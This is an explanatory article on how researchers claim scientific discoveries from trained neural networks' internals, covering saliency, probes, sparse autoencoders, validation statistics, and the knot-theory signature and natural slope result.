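# Scientific discoveries claimed from the internals of trained models

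## What does it mean to read a discovery out of a trained model?

A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Scientists train such networks on data from their own fields to predict, for example, a protein's shape from its sequence or a disease from a photograph of the eye. Some then examine the inside of the trained network, or model, and report that it has learned a previously unknown fact about proteins or eyes. A *read-out* is a statement about the world that people extract in this way from a trained model, as opposed to the model's predictions.

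Researchers look for discoveries inside trained models because a network that predicts better than every tool based on human knowledge has presumably learned something those tools lack, and whatever it learned must be somewhere in its weights. The hard part is extracting it in a form that people can understand and check.

### Why good prediction suggests a regularity

Training starts from random weights. The network makes a prediction for an example, and a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the right answer. A program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats over many examples. Researchers then test the network on examples they held back, because it could have done well on the training examples by memorising them.

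Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, work through a small case with records of Portuguese school students. They want to predict a student's mathematics grade, on a scale from 0 to 20. A straight-line model that uses only the grade in Portuguese comes out as

mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

Both fitted numbers can be interpreted directly. A student with an average grade in Portuguese can expect 10.46 in mathematics, and each additional point in Portuguese goes with another 0.77 points in mathematics. A three-layer neural network that uses all the recorded attributes cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but its weights can't be interpreted this way, because a large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

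The network as a whole still carries information about students. When the loss is the squared error, the best possible predictor is the average outcome among all cases with the same inputs, which statisticians write as E[Y | X]. This average is a property of the population and does not depend on the network. The network's predictions approach it as the loss approaches the lowest achievable value. But the average only describes an association. As Freiesleben and colleagues stress, no analysis of the network can show, without further assumptions, that better Portuguese causes better mathematics.

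Accuracy also doesn't show which regularity a network has found. Planetary orbits are a good test because physics has both Kepler's description, in which planets move on ellipses, and Newton's, in which a force that weakens with distance produces those ellipses. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted orbits accurately, even in systems outside its training data. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet. The forces it produced did not fit any sensible law of gravity, and the formula that best described them changed with the sample of solar systems.

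Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the earlier team's division of positions into 7,000 bins. With continuous coordinates and some noise in the training data, what the network encoded depended on how many past positions it received. A network given 100 encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, while one given only two encoded the force. The network that encoded the ellipse predicted better, so a physicist who knew neither law and examined the most accurate network would have found Kepler's geometry, which is true, but might have missed Newton's force.

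### Outputs, read-outs and "microscope AI"

In a read-out, the new knowledge comes from inspecting the model's internals, and the model's predictions serve mainly as evidence that there is something worth inspecting. Many discoveries credited to AI are outputs instead. For example, a network predicts a protein's structure and a laboratory confirms it, or an AI system writes a proof and mathematicians or a proof-checking program check it line by line. No one needs to know how the system arrived at its answer in either case.

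The interpretability researcher Chris Olah named this idea "microscope AI". *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by Evan Hubinger giving his understanding of Olah's thinking, describes training a model to predict, using interpretability tools to find out what it learned, and letting people act on that knowledge. Olah contrasts this with Google Translate, which is useful for its translations. A microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge the translator has learned.

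Olah's motive was safety. A model that people only study does not act in the world, so it avoids some of the dangers of AI agents. Olah still thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents. Hubinger was somewhat more hopeful in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He thought a better-informed human may be enough when only a few high-quality decisions are needed, but that fine motor control and cheap low-level decisions would be out of reach.

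*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that interpretability is about interpreting "the *model*, not the *world*". Its argument is that ordinary training doesn't force a network to organise what it learns into mechanisms, so there may be no mechanism inside to find. Posner and colleagues conclude that explanatory structure has to be introduced during training. The orbit experiments support the premise. The conclusion is too strong if it means that we can learn nothing from ordinary networks, because an association can be a good clue even when it isn't an explanation. One such network led mathematicians to a theorem about knots, which they then proved.

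### How people extract a read-out

*Attribution* is any method that scores how much each input or internal part contributed to a model's output. Gradient saliency, a simple version, asks how much the result would change if one input changed slightly. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, who did the work on knots, used the formula

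r_i = (1/N) × Σ |∂L/∂x_i|

Here x_i is the input being scored, L is the loss, and the sum runs over N examples. Others differentiate the model's output m(x) instead, which gives |∂m(x)/∂x_i|, the form in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, a 2023 review. The scores for all the inputs form a *saliency map*. For a photograph, the map shows which pixels matter.

A model that computes m = x₁² + 0.1x₂ has derivatives 2x₁ and 0.1. On two examples with x₁ = 3 and x₁ = −3, the first derivative is 6 and then −6. These would average to zero, so the formula takes absolute values first, giving scores of 6 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. The map correctly identifies x₁ as the more important input but doesn't show that the model squares it. The scores also depend on units. If x₂ is a length in metres, re-entering it in kilometres raises its score a thousandfold. Davies and colleagues therefore put all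 inputs on a common scale first.

A *transformer*, a type of network that processes a sequence of items such as words, genes or amino acids, computes attention weights as it runs, so researchers can read them directly. For each item, the network computes a relevance score for every item in the sequence and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three items become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network mixes information from the items in those proportions. A weight describes only how much one item draws on another at one step, and later steps may discard that information, so a large weight between two genes does not by itself show that they are linked in the cell.

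A *probe* is a simple classifier or straight-line fit that predicts a property the researcher already has in mind from a network's internal activity. It leaves the network unchanged, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares probes to thermometers in the hidden layers. If h is the list of numbers that a layer produces and y is the property's value, the researcher looks for the direction t that minimises the sum of (h·t − y)² over many examples. The usual measure of success is R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

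In the orbit network with two past positions, the probe for force reached an R² of about 0.999. In the network with 100 past positions, it still reached about 0.9, although that network encoded the ellipse far more exactly (0.998). A probe can thus recover a property from a network that probably relies on something else. As Vafa and colleagues point out, a probe cannot show which of several recoverable properties the model uses. Liu and colleagues add that one has to know what to probe for, a limitation that matters even more for discovery.

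Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get round that. The obvious way to find unfamiliar contents in a network would be to go through its units one at a time, but a single unit often responds to unrelated things. Freiesleben and colleagues show one in an image network that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees, and in 2022 they thought the analysis of single elements hopeless. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, small network that rewrites the first one's activity as a few active entries out of a large dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common form:

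z = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which multiplies the activity x by a table of weights, with the b terms as fixed offsets. TopK enforces sparsity by keeping the K largest results and setting the rest to zero, and ReLU removes any negative ones. The second line reconstructs the activity as x̂, and training minimizes the squared difference ‖x̂ − x‖². An older version uses a penalty, λ‖z‖₁, instead of TopK, and this penalty grows with the total size of the entries.

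Suppose the activity is (3, 3) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). With K = 1, the encoder keeps only the diagonal, at a strength of about 4.24, and that one entry rebuilds (3, 3). Each direction in the dictionary is called a *feature*. To interpret a feature, researchers look for what the inputs that activate it most strongly have in common, so its label is a guess by a person or, increasingly, a language model. Peng and colleagues concede that SAEs do poorly when the property is known in advance. On 113 yes-or-no tasks, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the language model's activity directly. They argue that SAEs are useful because they produce a list of candidates nobody had to specify.

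*In silico perturbation* means changing a gene in a model's input and recording how the model's representation of the cell changes. The best-known model used for this is Geneformer, a *foundation model*, which is a large model trained on broad unlabelled data and reused for many tasks. Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues trained its newer versions on about 104 million human cells (*Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions*, 2026). The model receives each cell as a list of genes, ranked by how active each gene is compared with its own typical level, and learns by predicting the identity of hidden genes. Researchers delete a gene by removing it from the list, which moves the genes below it up one place, as *Mouse-Geneformer* (2025) describes for the mouse version. They activate a gene by moving it to the top.

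The model turns each version of the list into a string of numbers, u before the change and v after. The usual measure of the shift is 1 minus their cosine similarity, (u·v)/(‖u‖‖v‖). For u = (1, 0) and v = (0.8, 0.6), the similarity is 0.8 and the shift is 0.2. That 0.2 is a distance inside the model, not a measured change in any gene's activity. *Multi-layered functional genomics prioritizes candidate effectors and regulatory mechanisms of ankylosing spondylitis* (2026) applies the method to genes for an inflammatory disease of the spine and treats the result as a way to rank candidates, "not direct causal proof".

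The most ambitious step is to replace the network with a short formula or a simple classifier that predicts as well. Davies and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts the number of faces of a solid, such as a cube or pyramid, from its number of vertices and edges, its volume and its surface area. Attribution should single out vertices and edges, which may lead someone to Euler's formula: faces = edges − vertices + 2. A cube has 12 edges and 8 vertices, so it has 6 faces. In their work on knots, a straight-line fit on one newly defined quantity matched the network's accuracy of 78%, where chance gave 25%. Anyone can check a formula without access to the network. But equal accuracy does not prove that the network worked the same way, since the two methods can be wrong on different cases.

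### Four claims in one

A report of a discovery from a model's internals contains four claims: the model uses a certain pattern, the researchers interpreted it correctly, the pattern is true of the world, and nobody knew about it before. Any one of these can be false while the other three are true, so each needs its own test.

Suppose a network predicts from photographs of vine leaves which plants will fall ill with a fungus, and its builders announce that yellowing along the central vein is an early sign of the disease. A probe may have found yellowing represented in the network's activity, and yellowing may be an early sign that growers had missed, even though the network bases its predictions on small spots at the leaf's edge. In that case, recolouring the veins would not change the predictions. The growers still gain a useful sign, but the method deserves little credit for it, and this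 success is no reason to trust its next read-out more.

The network might instead be responding to swelling in the central vein, where the saliency map lights up. Swollen veins would then be a real and previously unknown sign of the fungus, but the builders saw a bright line on the map and misidentified the feature. Saliency maps are especially open to this mistake because they mark only a place, and people have to decide what about that place matters.

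In another version, the network uses yellowing and the builders describe it correctly, but most of the sick plants grew in one vineyard, where the camera gave every picture a yellow tint. The vineyard is then a *confounder*, a third factor that produces an association without the claimed link. The pattern holds in these photographs but would vanish with a different camera. What counts as "true of the world" also depends on what the builders claimed. Yellowing may be a reliable sign of the fungus without being a cause of it, in which case a spray that turned the veins green again would save no vines.

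Finally, everything about the yellowing may be right but already in a growers' handbook from decades ago, which would make it a *rediscovery*. Rediscoveries are easy to miss because some of this literature uses "unknown" in a weaker sense. Peng and colleagues, for example, use "unknown concepts" to mean concepts that the researcher could not have named beforehand as the answer to the question, and they say that the concept itself may be familiar. A rediscovery is still some evidence that the method can find true things, but showing that a pattern is new to science requires searching what others have already written.

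## How can such a discovery be checked?

### Does the model use the pattern?

The most direct test is *ablation*, in which researchers remove or disable part of a model and see whether its behaviour changes. For a feature in a sparse autoencoder, they set its activity to zero, or to its average, and run the rest of the model. If the output stays the same, the model probably did not need the feature. But large networks often contain several pathways that can do the same job, and another may take over when one is disabled. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings in the field, lists this "hydra effect" among the reasons ablations mislead.

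Researchers can also retrain the network without the suspected input. If the retrained network predicts as well as before, the input was not essential, although a closely related input may have replaced it.

Retraining can also test the explanation method itself. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, shuffled the labels of a set of images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. On new images these networks did no better than chance. Their saliency maps should differ from those of properly trained networks, because the shuffled labels had no link to the images. Similarly, if a saliency map of a medical scan stays the same after the network is retrained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map can't have explained the diagnoses. In a second test, which needs no retraining, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained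 network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed.

Simple gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers were randomised. The maps had looked convincing because they traced the outlines of objects, which an edge detector, a kind of image filter, can do without a trained model. Integrated gradients, which multiplies averaged gradients by the input, was harder to judge. Randomisation scrambled the signs of its scores but left a bird's outline visible, so anyone judging by eye would have passed the method.

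Later experiments were more favorable to guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps for trained and random networks differed. The 2018 result thus depended partly on the choice of images, since a map that outlines the only object in an image is fairly good whatever the network's weights are.

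Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models and on copies with random weights. Another language model described each feature and then tried to recognise, from the description alone, which text activated it. In many settings, especially with larger models, it did about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. However, features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while those from trained networks became less tied to particular words in later layers.

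A readable label is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything, but a match with a complex known concept is better evidence. *InterPLM* (2024) trained SAEs on a randomised protein model and found features for single amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, but for none of the complex biological concepts it tested. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, found a similar pattern for language. SAEs from a trained model clearly beat those from a random one on most tests with known answers, but only slightly on automatic descriptions.

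In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the model. They held part of each sparse autoencoder (SAE) at or near random values and trained the rest on real activity. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. The team also built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, so they could check which ones the SAEs recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variation in the activity but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. This bias is a problem when searching for unknown patterns, because people are most likely to have missed the rare ones.

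*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, October 2026) tested the usual way of choosing features, which is to rank them by how closely their activity is associated with some behaviour across many inputs. A feature can get a high score on this measure, called a discovery score, without affecting the behaviour. Suppose two internal numbers, x₁ and x₂, are always equal and the output depends only on x₂. A probe that reads x₁ predicts the output perfectly and implies that raising x₁ by 1 raises the output by 1, but changing x₁ alone has no effect.

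Guo and colleagues prove that the problem is general. If an intervention moves the activity in a direction that the observed inputs never explored, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. The model's gradient supplies the missing information. For a change Δ to the internal activity H, the approximate effect on the output F is

α = E[Δ · ∇F(H)]

In words, one multiplies the change by the slope of the output in that direction and averages over inputs.

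They tried this on four language models, each with one SAE, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and tested them on 1,755 others. When they silenced single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of the cases where silencing had any effect, depending on the model. Probes were correct in 17–35% of these cases. This is worse than a coin toss because the probes, which read only the last position in the prompt, often predicted no change, and that counted as wrong. In an example the team picked afterwards as an illustration, a model had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Silencing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while silencing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

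Discovery scores remain useful for finding candidates, as Guo and colleagues say. A high score can also reflect a real association in the world, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the feature. The gradient is reliable only for moderate changes in a feature's activity. When the team pushed features to five times their highest observed activity, the gradient's predictions failed for most of them.

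### Is the pattern described correctly?

A label such as "swollen central vein" is a hypothesis about when a feature is active, so the natural test is to use it to predict new cases. Someone who has only the label sorts new inputs into those that should activate the feature and those that should not. The inputs need to include near misses, because if all the negative examples are photographs of cats, any label that mentions leaves will pass.

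The inputs used to label a feature all activate it strongly, so they can't show which relevant inputs fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 snippets of text that activate a feature and had it write ten more of the same kind. The share of new texts that activate the feature is its *sensitivity*. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

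The language model might have written poor examples. To test this, human raters compared its texts with the originals, without knowing which texts had failed to activate their feature. They judged 79% of the 62 failed texts indistinguishable from the originals, against 83% of the texts that did activate their feature. So the features, rather than the texts, caused most of the failures. Larger dictionaries also had lower average sensitivity.

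A feature's low sensitivity can look like an exception in nature. Suppose a feature is active at most binding sites in proteins but inactive in one protein family. A biologist might conclude that this family has a different kind of site. However, SAE training rewards having few active features, and Tian and colleagues describe how a general "math" feature can be inactive on algebra because a separate "algebra" feature activates instead. The same could happen with the binding-site feature, and the apparent exception would then result from how the SAE's dictionary divides up concepts rather than from a difference in the proteins.

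### Is it true?

A pattern can easily be an accident of the data when researchers have tested a great many. Suppose a protein model's SAE has 10,000 features and a database contains 400 annotations, such as "binds zinc". Testing every feature against every annotation makes

10,000 × 400 = 4,000,000 pairs.

The p-value of a pair is the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real link. Even if none of the links were real, about 4,000 of the 4,000,000 pairs would have a p-value below 0.001. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 1.25 in 100 million. The chance of one or more false links on the list is then at most 5%.

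Many real but weak links fail such a strict test. The usual alternative is to limit the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false links on the list. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) proposes doing this for SAE features with "knockoffs", decoys that copy the correlations among the original features but carry no information about the outcome beyond what those features carry. An original feature counts as a discovery only if its link to the outcome is stronger than its decoy's by a large enough margin.

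A random network is often a better baseline than chance, though. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because their analysis did not correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise with a random language model and 300 sentences from film reviews. Parts of the model correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe trained on its activity also predicted this with some success. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the weak correlations, but it won't remove an effect that is well above chance yet no larger than a random network produces.

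Even one well-run test leaves a lot of doubt if most candidates are false to begin with. Suppose that 5% of candidate findings are true, that the test detects 80% of the true ones (its *power*), and that it wrongly passes 5% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 are true and 40 of those pass. Of the 950 false ones, 47.5 pass on average. The share of positives that are true is

40 / (40 + 47.5) = 46%.

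The starting figure of 5% is an assumption, and only a systematic search can determine the right value. If it is 1% instead, the result drops to 14%.

A second test on new data removes most of the false findings. With the same power and error rate, 32 of the 40 true findings pass it, but only about 2.4 of the 47.5 false ones do, so 93% of what remains is true. This is why an *independent cohort*, a group of patients collected separately from those used to build the model, is so useful. But the calculation holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. In the earlier example of the vine leaves, photographs from a second vineyard would appear to confirm the false sign if they were taken with the same yellow-tinted camera.

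Researchers therefore have to look for confounders, for instance by comparing sick and healthy plants from the same vineyard. They also need a simple baseline, such as counting each plant's sick neighbours. If the baseline predicts the disease as well as the network does, the network's accuracy is not evidence that it has found something subtle in the leaves.

An experiment can rule out confounders that nobody has thought of. If researchers choose at random which plants to treat, the treatment is the only systematic difference between the treated and untreated plants. A claim that yellowing causes disease needs such an experiment, while a claim that yellowing is an early sign of disease needs only successful prediction in new vineyards. In mathematics, a proof is decisive. Even millions of examples that fit a general statement can't establish it, because a single counterexample would refute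 it.

### Is it new?

A feature that matches nothing in a database may still match something in a paper the database's curators have not yet processed. A literature search has to cover neighbouring fields and older names for the same thing, and a specialist is more likely to recognise an old result described in new terms.

Experts are easily impressed by a finding when they know it came from a powerful model, so a fair test hides the source of each finding. The organisers mix the candidate discoveries with established facts and read-outs from a random network, then ask the experts which are familiar, which are plausible and which are nonsense. If the experts find the random read-outs as plausible as the candidates, their approval of the candidates is weak evidence.

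The last check is whether a known variable explains the feature. Suppose a feature in images of cells has a correlation of 0.30 with a disease and 0.60 with the patient's age, and age has a correlation of 0.50 with the disease. The correlation that remains once age is held constant is

(0.30 − 0.60 × 0.50) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.50²)) = 0.

The feature adds no information about disease beyond age, at least in a linear analysis. It may be a good measure of age, and its association with disease is real, but doctors already knew that older people fall ill more often.

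### Illusions of understanding

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) worry more about scientists misjudging what they know than about false findings. Everyone relies on other people's knowledge and tends to mistake it for their own. People who search the internet for explanations, for example, overestimate how much they understand. They argue that scientists who trust an AI tool as they would a colleague can make the same mistake, and may take an accurate model of a phenomenon for an understanding of it. Messeri and Crockett call this an illusion of explanatory depth.

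Messeri and Crockett expect two more illusions if such tools come to dominate research. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, scientists may believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. In the illusion of objectivity, they may regard the tools as neutral, although the developers' choices and the training data shape the results. Much of the experimental evidence for the first of the three illusions comes from internet users and students, so its effect on working scientists is less clear. But read-outs are likely to encourage it. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people preferred simple and quantitative explanations, and a short formula or a neat label for a feature is both.

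Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, separates finding an idea from justifying it. An opaque network can point scientists to a promising hypothesis, and they don't need to understand the network if they justify the hypothesis by other means. The proof of the knot theorem, for example, relies on neither the network's accuracy nor the attribution scores.

A proof or an experiment, where one exists, deals with explanatory depth but not exploratory breadth, since a model trained on protein sequences can't lead to a hypothesis about anything that sequences don't record. Some findings also remain unexplained even though they are well tested. Ortmann, in *Of Opaque Oracles*, defends relying on opaque systems, using the protein-structure model AlphaFold2 as the example. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, reply that when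 scientists rely on a human expert, somebody still understands and can answer questions. They propose recording findings as "verified" or "understood". An association that holds in several cohorts can be verified without being understood, as was general anaesthesia, which doctors used for more than a century without a complete account of how it works.

### A scale of evidence

The scale below grades how well the evidence supports a read-out as its discoverers state it. It does not grade whether the read-out is new or whether the model uses it. A finding can skip grades, because a proven theorem, for example, does not need to be tested on a cohort.

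| Grade | Evidence | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plausible to experts | Specialists find the map, label or pattern sensible | A random network might produce something equally convincing |
| 2. Statistically supported | The pattern holds in held-back data after correction for the number of tests, and is stronger than in a random network | A confounder or a simpler rule may explain it |
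| 3. Controlled | It survives adjustment for known confounders and beats simple baselines | It may be peculiar to one dataset |
| 4. Replicated | It holds in independently collected data | The datasets may share a confounder, and the link may not be causal |
| 5. Proved or confirmed by experiment | There is a mathematical proof, or an experiment that tests the claim as stated | An experiment may not carry over to other conditions |

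## Did a neural network reveal a new theorem about knots?

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a tangled piece of string with its ends glued together. Two knots count as the same if one can be pulled into the shape of the other without cutting the string. The same knot can look very different in two drawings, so mathematicians compare knots by their *invariants*, quantities that don't depend on how the knot is drawn.

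Some knot invariants come from algebra and others from geometry, and mathematicians knew of few links between the two. In 2021 Davies and colleagues, from the AI company DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Sydney, used a neural network to find a new link and then proved a theorem about it. Nobody disputes the theorem, but people disagree about how much the network contributed.

### The signature and the cusp

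The algebraic invariant in this case is the *signature*. To compute it, one builds a matrix, a square table of numbers, from a surface whose edge is the knot. *A central limit theorem for the signatures of 2-bridge knots* (2026) defines the signature as the number of positive eigenvalues of this matrix minus the number of negative ones. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches one of its special directions, and it is negative if the matrix also reverses that direction.

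For the figure-eight knot, which has four crossings, one such matrix has the rows (−2, 1) and (1, 2). Its eigenvalues are √5 and −√5, so the signature is 1 − 1 = 0. For the simpler trefoil knot, one such matrix has the rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2). Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so the signature is −2. The matrix always has an even number of eigenvalues, none of them zero, so the signature is always even.

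The geometric invariants describe the space around the knot. Most knots are hyperbolic, which means this space can be given a hyperbolic geometry, where the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180°, as they do on a saddle. The space around a hyperbolic knot has only one complete geometry of this kind, so anything measured in it is an invariant of the knot. One example is its volume, which is about 2.03 for the figure-eight knot.

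In this geometry the missing knot is infinitely far away, at the end of a tube that keeps getting thinner, called the *cusp*. If one widens the tube until it touches itself, its boundary is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. KnotInfo's *Hyperbolic Invariants*, a page of an online database of knots, explains that this torus is flat. One can therefore cut it open and lay it out as a parallelogram without distortion. One side is the *meridian*, a short loop around the string, and the other is the *longitude*, a loop along the string. Mathematicians write the sides as complex numbers, μ for the meridian and λ for the longitude, where a + bi means a steps to the right and b steps up. They usually turn the picture so that λ points to the right, which leaves three ordinary numbers: λ, the real part of μ (Re μ) and its imaginary part (Im μ).

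### How the network led to natural slope

Davies and colleagues began with a hunch that a knot's hyperbolic geometry was related to its algebraic invariants. They chose the signature as the target because it is a whole number and easy to calculate even for large knots. They used the program SnapPy to calculate invariants for about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knots drawn with 80 crossings.

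The network took in about a dozen geometric measurements of each knot, passed them through three layers of 300 units, and output one of the possible signatures. It was right for 78% of the knots held out of training, compared with 25% for chance. Its errors were never larger than 2, the smallest error possible because signatures are even.

The team then scored the inputs by gradient saliency and retrained the network ten times to see how much the scores varied. Three measurements of the cusp stood out: λ, Re μ and Im μ. A new network that received only these three predicted as well as the first, so the other measurements add almost nothing to the prediction.

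People took the next step. Thinking about how μ and λ might combine, the mathematicians defined a new invariant, the *natural slope*:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

If you start at a point on the meridian and walk straight across the flat torus, at a right angle to the meridian, until you meet it again, you will have gone once along the longitude, minus some number of turns around the meridian. That number is the slope, and it need not be a whole number.

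For the figure-eight knot, one can turn the parallelogram so that μ = 1 and λ = 2√3·i. The two sides are at right angles, so λ/μ has real part 0 and the slope is 0. The signature is also 0.

A knot with 12 crossings, listed in tables as 12a52, has a signature of −8. Its measurements appear in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), the paper in which the team proved the theorem: λ = 27.7228 and μ = −1.2838 + 0.5145i. When λ is real, the slope equals λ·Re μ / ((Re μ)² + (Im μ)²), which gives

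27.7228 × (−1.2838) / (1.2838² + 0.5145²) ≈ −18.6

Half the slope is −9.3, fairly close to the signature of −8. In general, the signature is roughly half the slope. Rounding −9.3 to the nearest even number gives −10, which is off by 2. The network's prediction for this knot was also off by 2. A straight-line fit on the slope alone did as well as the network.

### The first conjecture and the theorem

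This was still only a pattern in data. Expecting that more complicated knots might stray further from it, the team conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

|2σ − slope| < c₁·vol + c₂

where σ is the signature and vol the volume. Several large datasets agreed with this. The team then went looking for trouble among closed braids, which are knots made by twisting parallel strands around each other and joining the top ends to the bottom ends. They generated about 36,000 of them, from braids with four, five or six strands and long runs of twists, and found counterexamples.

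Refuting such a conjecture takes an infinite family of knots in which the gap keeps growing while the volume does not, because large enough constants can accommodate any finite list. One such family comes from taking three strands of a knot that run side by side in the same direction and adding more and more full twists to them. Each twist changes the slope by about 9 but changes 2σ by only 8 on average, so the gap grows by about 1 per twist. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists are added, so for any choice of c₁ and c₂, the gap eventually exceeds the conjectured bound.

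Heavy twisting also creates a very short closed path around the twisted strands. The *injectivity radius*, written inj, is roughly half the length of the shortest such path outside the cusp, so it becomes small for exactly these knots. It was also one of the next most salient inputs after the three cusp measurements. With it, the team proved that there is a constant c such that every hyperbolic knot satisfies

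|2σ − slope| ≤ c·vol·inj⁻³

For the knots the team calculated, c must be at least 0.23392, and the team thinks it reasonable to conjecture that c is at most 0.3.

The theorem is much weaker than the pattern that inspired it. For a knot with a volume of 20 and an injectivity radius of 0.5, taking c = 0.3 lets the slope and 2σ differ by up to 0.3 × 20 × 8 = 48, so the signature could be up to 24 away from half the slope. In the data it was usually within 2. No one has explained why the fit is so good for ordinary knots. A sharper version in the same paper has a bound that depends only on the volume, as in the original conjecture, but it corrects the slope for short closed paths that link the knot an odd number of times. Odd numbers matter because twisting four strands together instead of three changes both the slope and 2σ by 16 per twist, so the gap does not grow.

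Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2024) published the proof in *Geometry & Topology*. The result seems to have been new to specialists too. The review *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture* (2024) reports that it surprised some topologists because the slope and the signature seem such different kinds of quantity.

The theorem also has uses within topology. One concerns the surfaces in four-dimensional space that have the knot as their edge. The genus of a surface is its number of handles, and mathematicians already knew that the genus of any such surface is at least |σ|/2. Combining this with the theorem gives

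genus ≥ |slope|/4 − (c/4)·vol·inj⁻³

so a knot with a large slope, a modest volume and no very short paths cannot be the edge of a simple surface. Another use concerns Dehn surgery, which makes new three-dimensional spaces by removing a tube around a knot and gluing it back differently. The signature limits which of these operations can produce a space that is not hyperbolic.

### Would ordinary statistics have been enough?

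*Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (Davis, 2021) argues that the network's role was small. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, divides the project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two: seeing that the signature was predictable, and narrowing the inputs down to three. People chose the candidate invariants, invented the slope, suspected the counterexamples and wrote the proof. Davis doesn't question the value of the mathematics, but argues that deep learning is most useful for data such as images, with huge numbers of inputs and very complicated rules. The knot data had about twelve inputs, of which three mattered, and nearly three million examples, so Davis expects that conventional statistics would have worked as well.

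Davis did not run such an analysis. The 2021 proof paper, however, mentions that early scatter plots already showed a link between the signature and Re μ, which anyone who had plotted the invariants against each other could have seen. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) also supports Davis in a general way. It describes an automated search for relations among two, three or more knot invariants, in which the most interesting results were relations between individual invariants.

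But a table of correlations would have missed the other two measurements, λ and Im μ. The mirror image of a knot has the opposite signature and the opposite Re μ, but the same λ and Im μ. For example, a knot with λ = 10 and μ = 1 + i has a slope of 5, and its mirror image has a slope of −5. In a collection that includes the mirror image of every knot, λ and Im μ therefore have zero correlation with the signature, although both help to determine its size. A statistician could avoid this problem by ignoring the sign of the signature, or by using a standard method that lets inputs interact, such as decision trees. So Davis's claim is plausible for statistics in general, but not for a table of correlations.

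A later re-analysis of the knot data makes the claim even more plausible. It used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which passes each input through an adjustable curve that people can inspect, instead of multiplying it by a weight. The smallest version combined 17 measurements into a single number and used that to predict the signature. This structure is close to an additive model, which statisticians have used since the 1980s. The network had about 200 adjustable numbers and was right 81.6% of the time. A laboratory at Georgia Tech then got 80% from an ordinary network with only 60 adjustable numbers.

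The re-analysis puts the original network at 300,000 adjustable numbers, but three layers of 300 units come to about 190,000, close to Davis's figure of 200,000. Either way, the network was far larger than it needed to be. The KAN's higher accuracy is less meaningful because the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The slope formula itself scored 83.1% in the re-analysis, but 78% when Davies and colleagues measured it.

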